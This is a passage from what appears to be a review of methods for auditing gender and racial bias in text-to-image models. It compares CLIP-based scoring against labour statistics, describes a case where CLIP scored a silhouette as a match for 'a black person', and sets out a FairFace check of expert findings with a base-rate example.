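Cohen and colleagues use a language model to write 15 more specific versions of a prompt, then use CLIP instead of questions to check which versions have no good match among 15 generated images. If no image matches "a female scientist", women may be missing from the images. The program then searches for the prompts with the worst scores. The researchers acknowledge that the language model's own biases can affect the result, since its list of versions replaces a reference distribution.

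They compared their score with US labour statistics, using Stable Diffusion 1.4's images of professions. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for *Stable Bias* and 0.64 for OpenBias. But when they replaced CLIP with each of two similar models, their correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62, below both other methods. The ranking of the three methods therefore depends on which model compares the images with the text.

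CLIP scores can also reflect the wrong meaning of a prompt. In ViBEx, the image that CLIP scored highest for "picture that shows a black person" was a dark silhouette, and none of the images showed anyone with dark skin. An automatic audit would record that score without catching the mistake, which a person looking at the image would notice immediately.

Eschner and colleagues checked 20 of the experts' findings by generating 50 new images for each and labelling the people with FairFace. The experts had tested four of these findings by generating images of the concept itself, and the check confirmed all four, including that "beautiful" produced mostly women and "happy" mostly men. Some concepts had seemed more typical of women when the experts compared existing images of women and men, but for most of these the new images showed mostly men.

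The experts may still be right, because Stable Diffusion 3 tends to draw men by default. Suppose a generator draws men 80% of the time when the prompt names no gender, and gives bare shoulders to 10% of the men and 20% of the women. Out of 100 people, 8 men and 4 women would have bare shoulders. A prompt for a person with bare shoulders could therefore produce mostly men, even though bare shoulders are twice as common among the women.
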